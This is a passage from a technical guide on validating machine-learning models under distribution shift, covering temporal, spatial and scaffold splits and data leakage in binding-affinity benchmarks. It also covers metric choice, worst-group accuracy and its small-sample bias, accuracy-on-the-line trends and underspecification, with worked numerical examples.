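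The alternative is walk-forward validation, which always trains on the past and tests on the next period. It is closer to real use, but it tests the model on only one sequence of events, which may have been unusually easy or hard to predict. Purged cross-validation can produce more tests from the same data. With six periods and two held out at a time, there are 15 splits, and each period is held out in five of them. However, most of these splits train the model on data from after a held-out period. A model tested on hospital admissions from early 2020 but also trained on those from 2021 would already have learned about covid-19, and purging a few weeks of data would not prevent that.

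### Splits by place

Nearby places tend to have similar soil, weather and vegetation, so a random split of map data often tests a model close to its training points. In spatial blocking, the developer divides the map into blocks and holds out whole blocks in turn. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) points out that locations at the edge of a block are still close to training data, and that a regular grid can put unrelated areas in one block, such as the two banks of a river. *Autocart* (2021), which introduces a method for spatial prediction, warns that very large blocks make a model look worse than it is, because in practice many predictions are for places close to existing measurements.

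Researchers disagree about whether blocking is too pessimistic in general. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reviews the dispute. Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Ploton and colleagues (2020) criticised random cross-validation for ignoring the similarity of nearby points. The choice of evaluation method can change the results a great deal. In Ploton and colleagues' study of forest biomass in central Africa, the share of variation that the model appeared to explain ranged from 14% to 53% depending on how they evaluated it. For a global map of nematode worms, another team got 46% with random cross-validation and 19% with spatial cross-validation.

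These gaps don't show which method is right. Wadoux and colleagues (2021) argued against blocking in "Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy". They objected that removing a whole block forces the model to predict far from its data, even if the finished map will seldom require this. In their simulations, blocking greatly overestimated the error when the training points were spread randomly or almost randomly over the map. They recommended measuring accuracy at a random sample of locations from the whole map, with random cross-validation as a possible fallback. But they also found that random cross-validation considerably overestimated accuracy when the training points were clustered, as its critics had said.

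Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the simulation, using forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin. They knew the simulated biomass everywhere, so they could compare each error estimate with the model's true error. They tried four layouts of training points, 100 times each. Random cross-validation worked well when the points were randomly spread, but was too optimistic for the other layouts. Blocking was generally too pessimistic, but it was too optimistic when the model had to predict for a separate region, because that region contained conditions that none of the training data covered.

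Both sides are therefore right about some maps. Environmental data are often clustered because people measure where access is easy or where a problem is already known, so random cross-validation is a risky default. Blocking is also risky, because it can overestimate error by so much that an agency could reject a useful map.

Sometimes random and spatial validation err in the same direction. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities and is harder to predict there, so the stations overrepresented the difficult cases. Reweighting the held-out errors to match the whole country typically gave an error estimate 15–35% lower than the random and spatial methods did. The size of this correction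 is uncertain because there was no complete set of measurements to check it against and the weighting reduced the effective sample to only 63 stations.

### Splits by molecular structure

Drug researchers often want predictions for molecules unlike any they have tested. They can group molecules by scaffold, roughly the core structure to which chemists attach other parts, and hold out whole groups. OGB-MolPCBA, a WILDS dataset, contains 437,929 molecules with results from up to 128 laboratory tests each. Its training set has the 44,930 largest scaffold groups, with an average of 7.8 molecules each. The next 31,361 largest groups form the validation set, and the test set has 43,793 molecules, each with its own scaffold.

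Koh and colleagues scored models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. Average precision was 34.4 out of 100 on a random split and 27.2 on the scaffold split. The two splits have different test molecules, so some of the gap could be due to one test set being harder than the other. Koh and colleagues think the gap is more likely too small, because many molecules in the random test set also had scaffolds that were absent from training, which made the random split a partial test on new scaffolds.

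Whether 27.2 is the relevant figure depends on the project. A company screening a varied chemical library for a first lead will encounter many new scaffolds. A team testing small changes to a lead it has already found will mostly stay within one scaffold, and if the training data include that scaffold, the split may understate how well the model will perform.

Two molecules with different scaffolds can still be very similar, so it helps to measure similarity directly. Chemists often use the Tanimoto score, which compares lists of structural features and runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a match). *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) audits a popular dataset for finding active molecules. For one protein, it found 323 pairs of active molecules, one in training and one in validation, with a score of at least 0.6, and many were above 0.9. It also found 2,491 inactive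 molecules that were mistakenly included in both the training and validation sets.

### A leakage correction in drug binding

When a model predicts how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, data can leak from the training set into the test set through either the protein or the molecule. Many of these models train on PDBbind, a database of 19,443 protein–molecule pairs, and are tested on CASF2016, a separate benchmark of 285 pairs. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared PDBbind with CASF2016 and an earlier version of the benchmark. They looked for entries with similar proteins, similar molecules in similar positions and similar binding strengths, and found nearly 600 close matches, which affected 49% of the benchmark pairs.

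They then removed the matching pairs from the training data, along with many near-duplicates within the training data, and called the result CleanSplit. The table shows the error on CASF2016 before and after this change. Binding strength is on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

| Method | Trained on original data | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
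| Average of the five most similar training pairs | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a 2018 neural network | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, Graber and colleagues' own model | 1.223 | 1.308 |

Pafnucy's typical error rose from a factor of about 11 to about 30. It was clearly better than GEMS on the original data but clearly worse on CleanSplit. On the original data, averaging the answers for the five most similar training pairs did about as well as some published neural networks.

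CleanSplit has about 12% fewer training pairs, which might have raised the errors by itself. Graber and colleagues could check this for GEMS because 144 of the 285 test pairs had no close match even in the original training data. On those 144, the error of GEMS was 1.483 with the original data and 1.367 with CleanSplit, so training on less data had helped. The figures for the original data also imply that its error on the other 141 pairs was only about 0.88.

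The corrected scores may also be biased. Graber and colleagues kept training pairs that resembled a test pair but had a binding strength more than ten times higher or lower, because such contrasts can be informative. The close matches that remain are therefore the ones most likely to mislead a model, which may make the corrected errors slightly too high. The score for GEMS may have the opposite bias. GEMS did much worse on CleanSplit at first, and its developers then changed its design substantially. If they used benchmark scores to guide those changes, the final score somewhat overstates the model's accuracy.

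Random validation within the training data had the same weakness. Nearly half of the original training pairs belonged to a cluster of similar pairs, so a shuffled validation set contained many easy cases. Removing the worst clusters worsened GEMS's cross-validation scores but improved its test scores, so a developer relying on random cross-validation would have rejected the change.

Other corrections to PDBbind have had similar effects. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) splits the data so that both proteins and molecules differ between the training, validation and test sets, and adds a test set of structures published since 2020. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that on the new split, the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength falls by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models.

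A clean split of a team's own data does not help if part of the model was already trained on the test cases. *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark* (2025) checked a benchmark of 444 proteins and 72 molecules against the structures used to train Boltz-2, a large pretrained model. The largest source of those structures contained 246 of the proteins and 47 of the molecules, but only 119 of the benchmark's 31,824 protein-molecule pairs. Because so few of the pairs overlapped, it is unclear how much the overlap helped Boltz-2. Anyone who builds on a pretrained model should make the same check if its training data are public.

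### Comparing distances with deployment

A developer can test any split by checking whether the validation examples are about as far from the training data as the deployment cases will be. For maps, Linnenbrink and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest training point from each validation point and from each place on the map, then compare the two sets of distances. The test requires a list of the places where the model will make predictions, but no labels for them.

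Suppose a river has water-quality gauges at 0, 1, 2, 50, 51 and 52 kilometres, and an agency wants predictions at each of the 47 whole-kilometre marks that have no gauge. Those marks are on average 12.3 km from the nearest gauge, and at most 24 km. Holding out one gauge at a time leaves each held-out gauge only 1 km from the nearest training gauge. Holding out each group of three neighbouring gauges together raises the average distance to 49 km. Compared with the agency's task, the first split is probably too easy and the second too hard.

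The Wasserstein distance is one measure of the mismatch, computed here by sorting both sets of distances and averaging the gaps between corresponding values. It is 11.3 km for the first split and 36.7 km for the second. No other split would match the deployment distances well, because any two of these gauges are either at most 2 km or at least 48 km apart. The agency needs a gauge at an intermediate distance from the existing ones.

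With more data points, software can search for a split that matches. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes one such method, nearest neighbour distance matching. In Linnenbrink and colleagues' simulations, a later version gave reliable estimates for every layout except the one that required predictions for a separate region.

The same check works for other kinds of data if the developer can find a suitable measure of distance. For molecules, this could be the Tanimoto score between each compound a company plans to screen and the most similar one in the training set. For data collected over time, it is the age of the training data. If a team retrains every January and uses the model all year, the average case arrives about six months after the training data end, so a validation set drawn only from the first month after training is too easy.

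Distance is harder to define for hospitals, where the scanner or the staining method may matter more than geography. One measure may not be enough, since matching distances in kilometres would not have corrected for the excess of city stations in the German pollution map. Distances between inputs also cannot show that the right answers have changed. But if images from a new hospital are further from the training images than those from any held-out hospital, the check still shows that none of the developer's validation scores were measured under comparable conditions.

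## Which metric is reported

A metric summarizes a model's right and wrong answers on held-out examples in one number, and different metrics can give very different impressions of the same model. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images (*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 2026). Its accuracy was 0.87, but it found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was high because the model was right about 94% of the other images, which made up most of the test set. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of about 0.85.

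In the definitions below, a positive is a member of the class that the model is meant to find, such as an enlarged heart.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Share of all examples that the model labels correctly |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of positives that the model flags |
| Specificity | Share of negatives that the model does not flag |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity (with more classes, the mean of the recall for each class) |
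| Precision | Share of flagged examples that are positive |
| Macro F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), computed for each class and averaged with equal weight |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, counting ties as half |
| Calibration error | Average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, after grouping examples with similar predictions and weighting each group by size |
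| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy in the group where the model does worst |
| Low-percentile accuracy | Accuracy for, say, the user at the 10th percentile when users are ranked by accuracy |

The X-ray model's balanced accuracy was 0.70 and its AUROC was 0.85. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the images, so it does not reflect the threshold at which this model missed more than half of the cases. A hospital that can lower the threshold will find more enlarged hearts but will also have more false alarms. If the threshold is fixed, sensitivity and specificity are more informative.

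### One classifier in two clinics

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. Its developer validates it in a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, and a clinic then uses it to screen patients, 2% of whom have the disease. This is label shift, so ill patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients.

Of 1,000 hospital patients, 200 are ill. The classifier flags 180 of them and 80 healthy patients, so its precision is 180/260, or 0.69. Of 1,000 people at the screening clinic, 20 are ill. The classifier flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so its precision is 18/116, or 0.16.

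| Metric | Hospital, 20% ill | Screening, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.08 |

For the last row, the classifier assigns each flagged patient a 69% probability of disease and everyone else 2.7%. Both figures are correct in the hospital, but at the screening clinic the true rates are 16% and 0.2%.

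A developer who reported only the first three rows could call the classifier perfectly robust, although five out of six alarms at the clinic would be false. But the developer can predict this before release, since sensitivity, specificity and the expected prevalence π determine precision:

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

This calculation relies on label shift. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which properties of a model stay the same between groups of people under different kinds of shift, and the same reasoning applies to two clinics. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same if the model does not use group membership as an input. Under covariate shift, the best possible model stays calibrated, but its sensitivity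 and specificity generally change. A developer therefore needs some idea of the likely shift before relying on any of these metrics to stay constant.

### Confidence and perplexity

Perplexity, a common metric for language models, takes into account the model's confidence in each answer, which accuracy does not. It is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and higher values are worse.

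A model that chooses between two answers, is 80% sure every time, and is right 80% of the time has a perplexity of 1.65. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% sure has a perplexity of 2.01. The second model is more accurate, but a developer who chose by perplexity would reject it. On familiar data, where the second model might be right 99% of the time, its confidence would be justified and its perplexity would be only 1.06.

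In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They used strings of up to 16 digits and saved a version of the network every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar length, versions with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between the logarithm of perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so versions with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. An artificial task cannot show how common this is in practice, but this result is a good reason to measure accuracy directly whenever labels are available.

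Perplexity can also be low when a long output contains a mistake. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 digits and gives the right digit a probability of 0.999 in 999 places and 0.001 in the last. The copy is wrong, but the perplexity is about 1.008. Veličković and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of language models, a model that confidently copies one sufficiently long string will miscopy another string with almost the same perplexity.

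### Rare classes

Average accuracy gives every example equal weight, so common classes dominate it. In the iWildCam animal photographs, the ten most common of the 182 classes make up about 70% of the images, and the largest class is "empty", meaning no animal is present. Koh and colleagues found that average accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones, while macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell by a third. A park that wants to monitor endangered animals should pay more attention to macro F1.

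Accuracy and macro F1 can give opposite results for which cameras are harder. Koh and colleagues used two sets of new cameras, one for validation and one for testing. The model's accuracy was lower on the validation cameras (62.7% against 71.6%), but its macro F1 was higher (37.4 against 31.0). The sets differed in their proportion of empty photographs, which affects accuracy, and in the species present, which affects macro F1. Neither difference in score is much evidence of how well the model recognises a given animal.

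An accuracy score can improve under shift while the model becomes less useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) used one of four language models to turn each working adult's record into a list of numbers. They trained models on records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them in Puerto Rico, where far fewer people do. In a comparison with one set of hyperparameters, accuracy was higher in Puerto Rico than in California for three of the four language models, while the F1 score was lower for all four.

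Many other models in the study gave the same answer for everybody, and in Puerto Rico these were among the most accurate. If 90% of people earn less than $50,000, always predicting the lower income gives an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro F1 of only 0.47. With two classes, a model that always gives the same answer cannot have a macro F1 above 0.5, however high its accuracy.

Sometimes the most useful metric covers only part of the output. Koh and colleagues scored a code-completion model separately on class and method names, because programmers mostly use code completion for these. In unfamiliar projects, accuracy on the names fell by 7.5 points, compared with 4.9 points when easy items such as punctuation also counted.

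### Averages and worst groups

CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, contains about 450,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, into toxic and non-toxic groups, making 16 groups in total. Accuracy in a toxic group is the model's sensitivity for that identity, and accuracy in a non-toxic group is its specificity. The standard model they trained around 2020 had an accuracy of 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group.

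It matters to report results separately for toxic and non-toxic comments because a model can err in opposite directions for different identities. Koh and colleagues trained a later model to balance its performance on the two kinds of comment. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people and 7.4% of those that mentioned Christians. It missed 20.4% of toxic comments that mentioned Black people and 30.8% of those that mentioned Christians. Combining the toxic and non-toxic comments for each identity would partly conceal both problems.

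The first model's two scores differed by 36 points partly because it did worse on toxic comments in general, which were a minority of the data. When Koh and colleagues gave toxic comments more weight in training, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. A team that monitored only the average would have judged the new model slightly worse.

When a model is tested on thousands of users, the lowest score often belongs to someone with unusual data, so developers may report a low percentile instead. For Amazon reviews by new users, the standard model predicted the star rating correctly 71.9% of the time on average, but 53.8% for the user at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for individual users ranged from 12% to 100%.

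The group with the lowest accuracy can also change under shift. On satellite images from the training years, the land-use model's accuracy was 69.1% in Africa, almost the highest of the five regions. On images from 2016 onwards, it was 32.3%, by far the lowest. Average accuracy fell much less, from 59.7% to 53.0%. The lowest regional accuracy in the training years was 58.3%, in a different region, so reporting it would not have shown that Africa was the region to worry about.

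### Small groups

The lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80 in each of ten groups, and its developer tests it on 50 examples from each. Each group's score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 0.057. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.71 on average, and 47% of the time at least one group will score 0.70 or less. With 500 examples per group, the lowest score would average about 0.77. With 100 groups of 50, it would average about 0.65. A developer who divides people into more groups will therefore report a lower worst-group accuracy even if the model works equally well for everyone.

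Settings missing from the data bias the worst observed accuracy in the opposite direction, making it too high. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of differences between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst, exaggerate those differences for the same reason. For the variance of group scores, they give an exact relation:

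expected variance of observed scores = variance of true accuracies + average sampling variance

A developer can estimate the last term and subtract it. When Lum and colleagues made such a correction on a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

The correction for chance can also be small. In the Amazon test, the reported 10th percentile of users' accuracy was 53.8%, which is 18.1 points below the average. Each user had 75 reviews, and Koh and colleagues calculated that chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, or 6.5 points below the average, if the model were equally accurate for everyone. The 6.5 points can't simply be subtracted from the 18.1, because chance and real differences between users combine by adding their variances. If users' scores are roughly normally distributed, the observed standard deviation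 is about 14 points, and chance alone would produce one of about 5. The true standard deviation is then √(14² − 5²), or about 13 points, which puts the true 10th percentile at about 55%, only slightly above the reported figure.

A simple precaution is to use half of the held-out data to find the worst group and the other half to score it. In the ten-group example, the score from the second half would average 0.80. This score is unbiased for the chosen group, but with noisy data the developer may have chosen the wrong group.

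### Who chooses the groups

Worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined. For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues merged five labels into one LGBTQ identity and merged the Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other labels into "other religions". They left out comments about mental illness because there were too few. Each remaining identity had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments, which limits small-sample bias. The standard model caught only 57.4% of toxic comments about "other religions", and this combined score can't be used to tell whether the model did much worse for one of them.

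Groups defined by several characteristics quickly become too small to evaluate reliably. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes test set of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only six are Hispanic women over 80. Teams often drop such small groups or put them in a catch-all category. The paper instead uses regression to estimate performance in each group with the help of data from the others, and finds this considerably more accurate than scoring small groups separately. *SureMap* (2024) explains that a group's own average is unbiased but noisy, while the overall average is more stable but wrong for any group that differs from the rest.

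*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends defining groups before validation, based on the decision the results will inform, and reporting worst-group performance alongside the average. Defining the groups in advance prevents a developer from choosing flattering ones afterwards. However, whoever frames the decision then determines the groups, so the people the model will affect may need a say at that stage.

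Recent guidance on clinical prediction models also emphasises patient subgroups. Bissoto and colleagues cite the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI on detailed subgroup analysis and the study-appraisal tool PROBAST+AI on systematic assessment of bias. Practice is well behind this guidance. They also cite a review of AI medical devices authorised in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age.

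The choice of metric affects which group appears worse off. The X-ray model's accuracy was 0.83 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients, but it found 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and only 43% among white patients. If the main danger is a missed diagnosis, the model performed worse for white patients.

A gap in accuracy between groups does not always mean that a better model is possible. Suppose every patient has either a 10% or a 40% risk of a disease, and nothing in the data allows a finer prediction. The most accurate model predicts "no disease" for everyone. It is right 84% of the time in a group where 80% of patients are at the lower risk, and 66% of the time in a group where 20% are. Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking for such effects by reweighting the groups to make them comparable. Here, comparing patients at equal risk would remove the gap. The developer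 could conclude that retraining on the same information is unlikely to help, but the model would still be right for only 66% of patients in the second group.

### When group labels are missing

If nobody recorded the patients' race, a developer can estimate it from other information, but errors in the estimates distort comparisons of the model's accuracy between groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in one group and 70% accurate in another of equal size, and a random 20% of the people in each are assigned to the wrong group. The measured accuracies will be 86% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Real errors are seldom random. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies a common method that estimates race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses, and proposes limits on how large the resulting bias could be. The bias depends partly on whether race is related to the outcome in ways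 that surname and address do not capture, which is hard to check without records of race.

An algorithm can also find the groups. Bissoto and colleagues clustered the chest X-rays into 15 groups, using the model's own predictions together with image features from a separate, non-medical model.

| Measure | Range over recorded groups | Range over discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
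| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

One discovered group consisted mainly of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy on this group was 0.89, slightly above its overall accuracy, but it detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers, although only 200 test images were labeled for pacemakers. Both clusters gave doctors something specific to investigate.

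The ranges are wider partly because of the method. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model had flagged almost every image, so its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02. Clustering on predictions is likely to produce such a group even when the patients have nothing else in common. Several other groups had no clear description, and two with similar descriptions differed by 24 points in sensitivity. Discovered groups are better for finding possible problems than for reporting a headline worst-group score, and a developer should confirm any problem on new data.

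### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers also use worst-group accuracy to compare training methods on public datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that different datasets often rank the methods differently. In Waterbirds, models distinguish water birds from land birds, and the background usually indicates the right answer. NICO++ contains photographs of objects in varied surroundings. Across published results for 22 methods, worst-group scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

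The results in WILDS show a similar conflict. A method that concentrates training on the worst group raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%. But it lowered worst-region accuracy on the satellite images by 1.5 points and left 10th-percentile accuracy on Amazon reviews almost unchanged.

Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark of this kind. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem. The ImageNetBG dataset failed all three. A standard model's accuracy varied so little across the dataset's groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, that the dataset had no real worst group.

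Comparing a standard model with one trained to give small groups more weight can show which benchmarks are similar. The statistic K is the logarithm of how many times more probability the reweighted model gives to the correct labels in the worst group than the standard model does. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, where a misleading background causes much of the difficulty, and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting does not help. The two datasets therefore test for different weaknesses, which averaging their scores would hide.

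Bell and colleagues suggest that a team choose the training method that did best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of its own data. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, this gave a worst-region accuracy of 59.3%, only slightly better than the 58.7% from choosing the method that did best on average across all benchmarks. Calculating K requires group labels, and a team that has those can also measure worst-group accuracy on its own data.

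## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy elsewhere

Developers often deploy the model with the best accuracy on familiar, or in-distribution (ID), data, assuming that the ranking of candidates will carry over to new settings. Noise, leakage or a badly chosen metric can make the ID ranking wrong. Even if the ID scores are exact, the models may rank differently on out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

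The second step of the argument is about how the models rank, not how accurate they are. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested large models pretrained to make predictions from tables, using datasets on credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. Every model did worse under shift on all three. These drops do not refute the argument, because the ranking would stay the same if every model lost ten points.

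### The trend line

Miller and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that models rank similarly on familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, varying the architecture, random seed, training method and amount of data. They scored each model on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from another distribution, then plotted one score against the other. The table shows how closely the points followed a straight line for four of the distribution shifts.

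| Training distribution | Other distribution | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated images of household objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |

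The lines are straight only on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

Tuning a model changed its in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but the model stayed on the line relating the two. On CIFAR-10, this was true of changes to model size, regularisation and training time, and even of training on as little as 1% of the data. Where such a line holds, a developer who improves ID accuracy can expect OOD accuracy to improve too.

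Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in one simple case. Two equally common classes form round, normally distributed clouds of points, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ and so has hardly any effect, which leaves

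Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy gets 81.5% after the shift, and one with 95% gets 87.5%. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same because the same factor applies to every model.

The proof requires that the clouds of data points keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this condition by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

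### Effective robustness

The line predicts a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Effective robustness is the actual OOD accuracy minus this prediction. In the example with a slope of 0.7, a model with 90% ID accuracy and 84% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 2.5 points. A second model, with 95% ID accuracy and 86% OOD accuracy, has an effective robustness of −1.5 points. Researchers can use effective robustness to find out whether a training method raises OOD accuracy by more than the gain in ID accuracy predicts, but a customer should prefer the second model because it is more accurate in the new setting.

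Pretraining on other data sometimes changes how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but followed the same linear trend as networks without pretraining. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different trend. One possible reason is that ImageNet has more varied camera angles than the wildlife photographs, whereas satellite images are all taken from above.

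Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on CIFAR-10. These models lost less accuracy on the re-created test set than the usual linear trend predicts, but they still lost some. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new test set being harder.

### Close candidates

A high R² across hundreds of models does not guarantee the order of a shortlist. Suppose a developer's candidates vary a tenth as much in ID accuracy as the 162 satellite models, but scatter around the line by the same amount. The explained share of the variation falls from 0.984 to

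0.984 × 0.01 / (0.984 × 0.01 + 0.016), or about 0.38.

The line can therefore rule out a poor model while being of little help in choosing between two good ones.

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 designs for a vision transformer, a common type of image model, on ImageNet and on eight altered or unusual versions of it, including sketches and blurred photographs. The designs' accuracies spanned an average range of 1.39 points on ImageNet and 3.80 points on the other versions, where the widest range was 11.85 points. The best design of each size on ImageNet was generally not the best on the other versions. A design's ImageNet rank best predicted its performance on the version with the mildest changes.

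Accuracy could still follow a trend line across a wider range of models, since a narrow range of in-distribution scores weakens any correlation. The 3,000 designs also shared weights from three large trained networks, so designs trained separately might vary more or less.

### The Camelyon17 spread

On some shifts, there is no useful linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, even across a wide range of models. Miller and colleagues found this for an early version of iWildCam, which had a leaky split, and for the Camelyon17 tumour images. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on tissue from the new hospital. The task has two balanced classes, so 50% is no better than guessing.

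The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Training on randomly altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

Some of the spread in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy may come from the test data. The test patches all come from ten slides, so a model that handles one slide badly can get thousands of patches wrong. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building datasets from altered copies of a few images. Repetition in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than repetition in the training set did. A developer who tests on data from one small outside hospital should therefore be cautious about both very good and very bad results.

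### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers a general explanation for such spreads. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models with about the same held-out performance. The validation score cannot distinguish between these models, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

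They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days, so data from the first weeks fit both equally well. But without any intervention, the first disease would infect about 30% of the population at its peak, and the second about 5%. More early case counts would not distinguish the two diseases, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

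To test for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. These versions differed only in the last stage of training. The table gives the mean accuracy of each set, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

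| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and by half a point on ordinary ones. Copies that did slightly better on ordinary images were not reliably better on the corrupted ones. The larger network was much more accurate under every shift, but its copies still varied far more on images with altered contrast than on ordinary ones.

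Underspecification differs from a flaw that any good model would learn from the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and one diagnostic model relied heavily on the ink. Since ink helps on held-out images of this kind, retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same fault. When a training procedure is underspecified, some of the models it produces may work well in the new setting, but the developer cannot tell which ones from their in-distribution scores.

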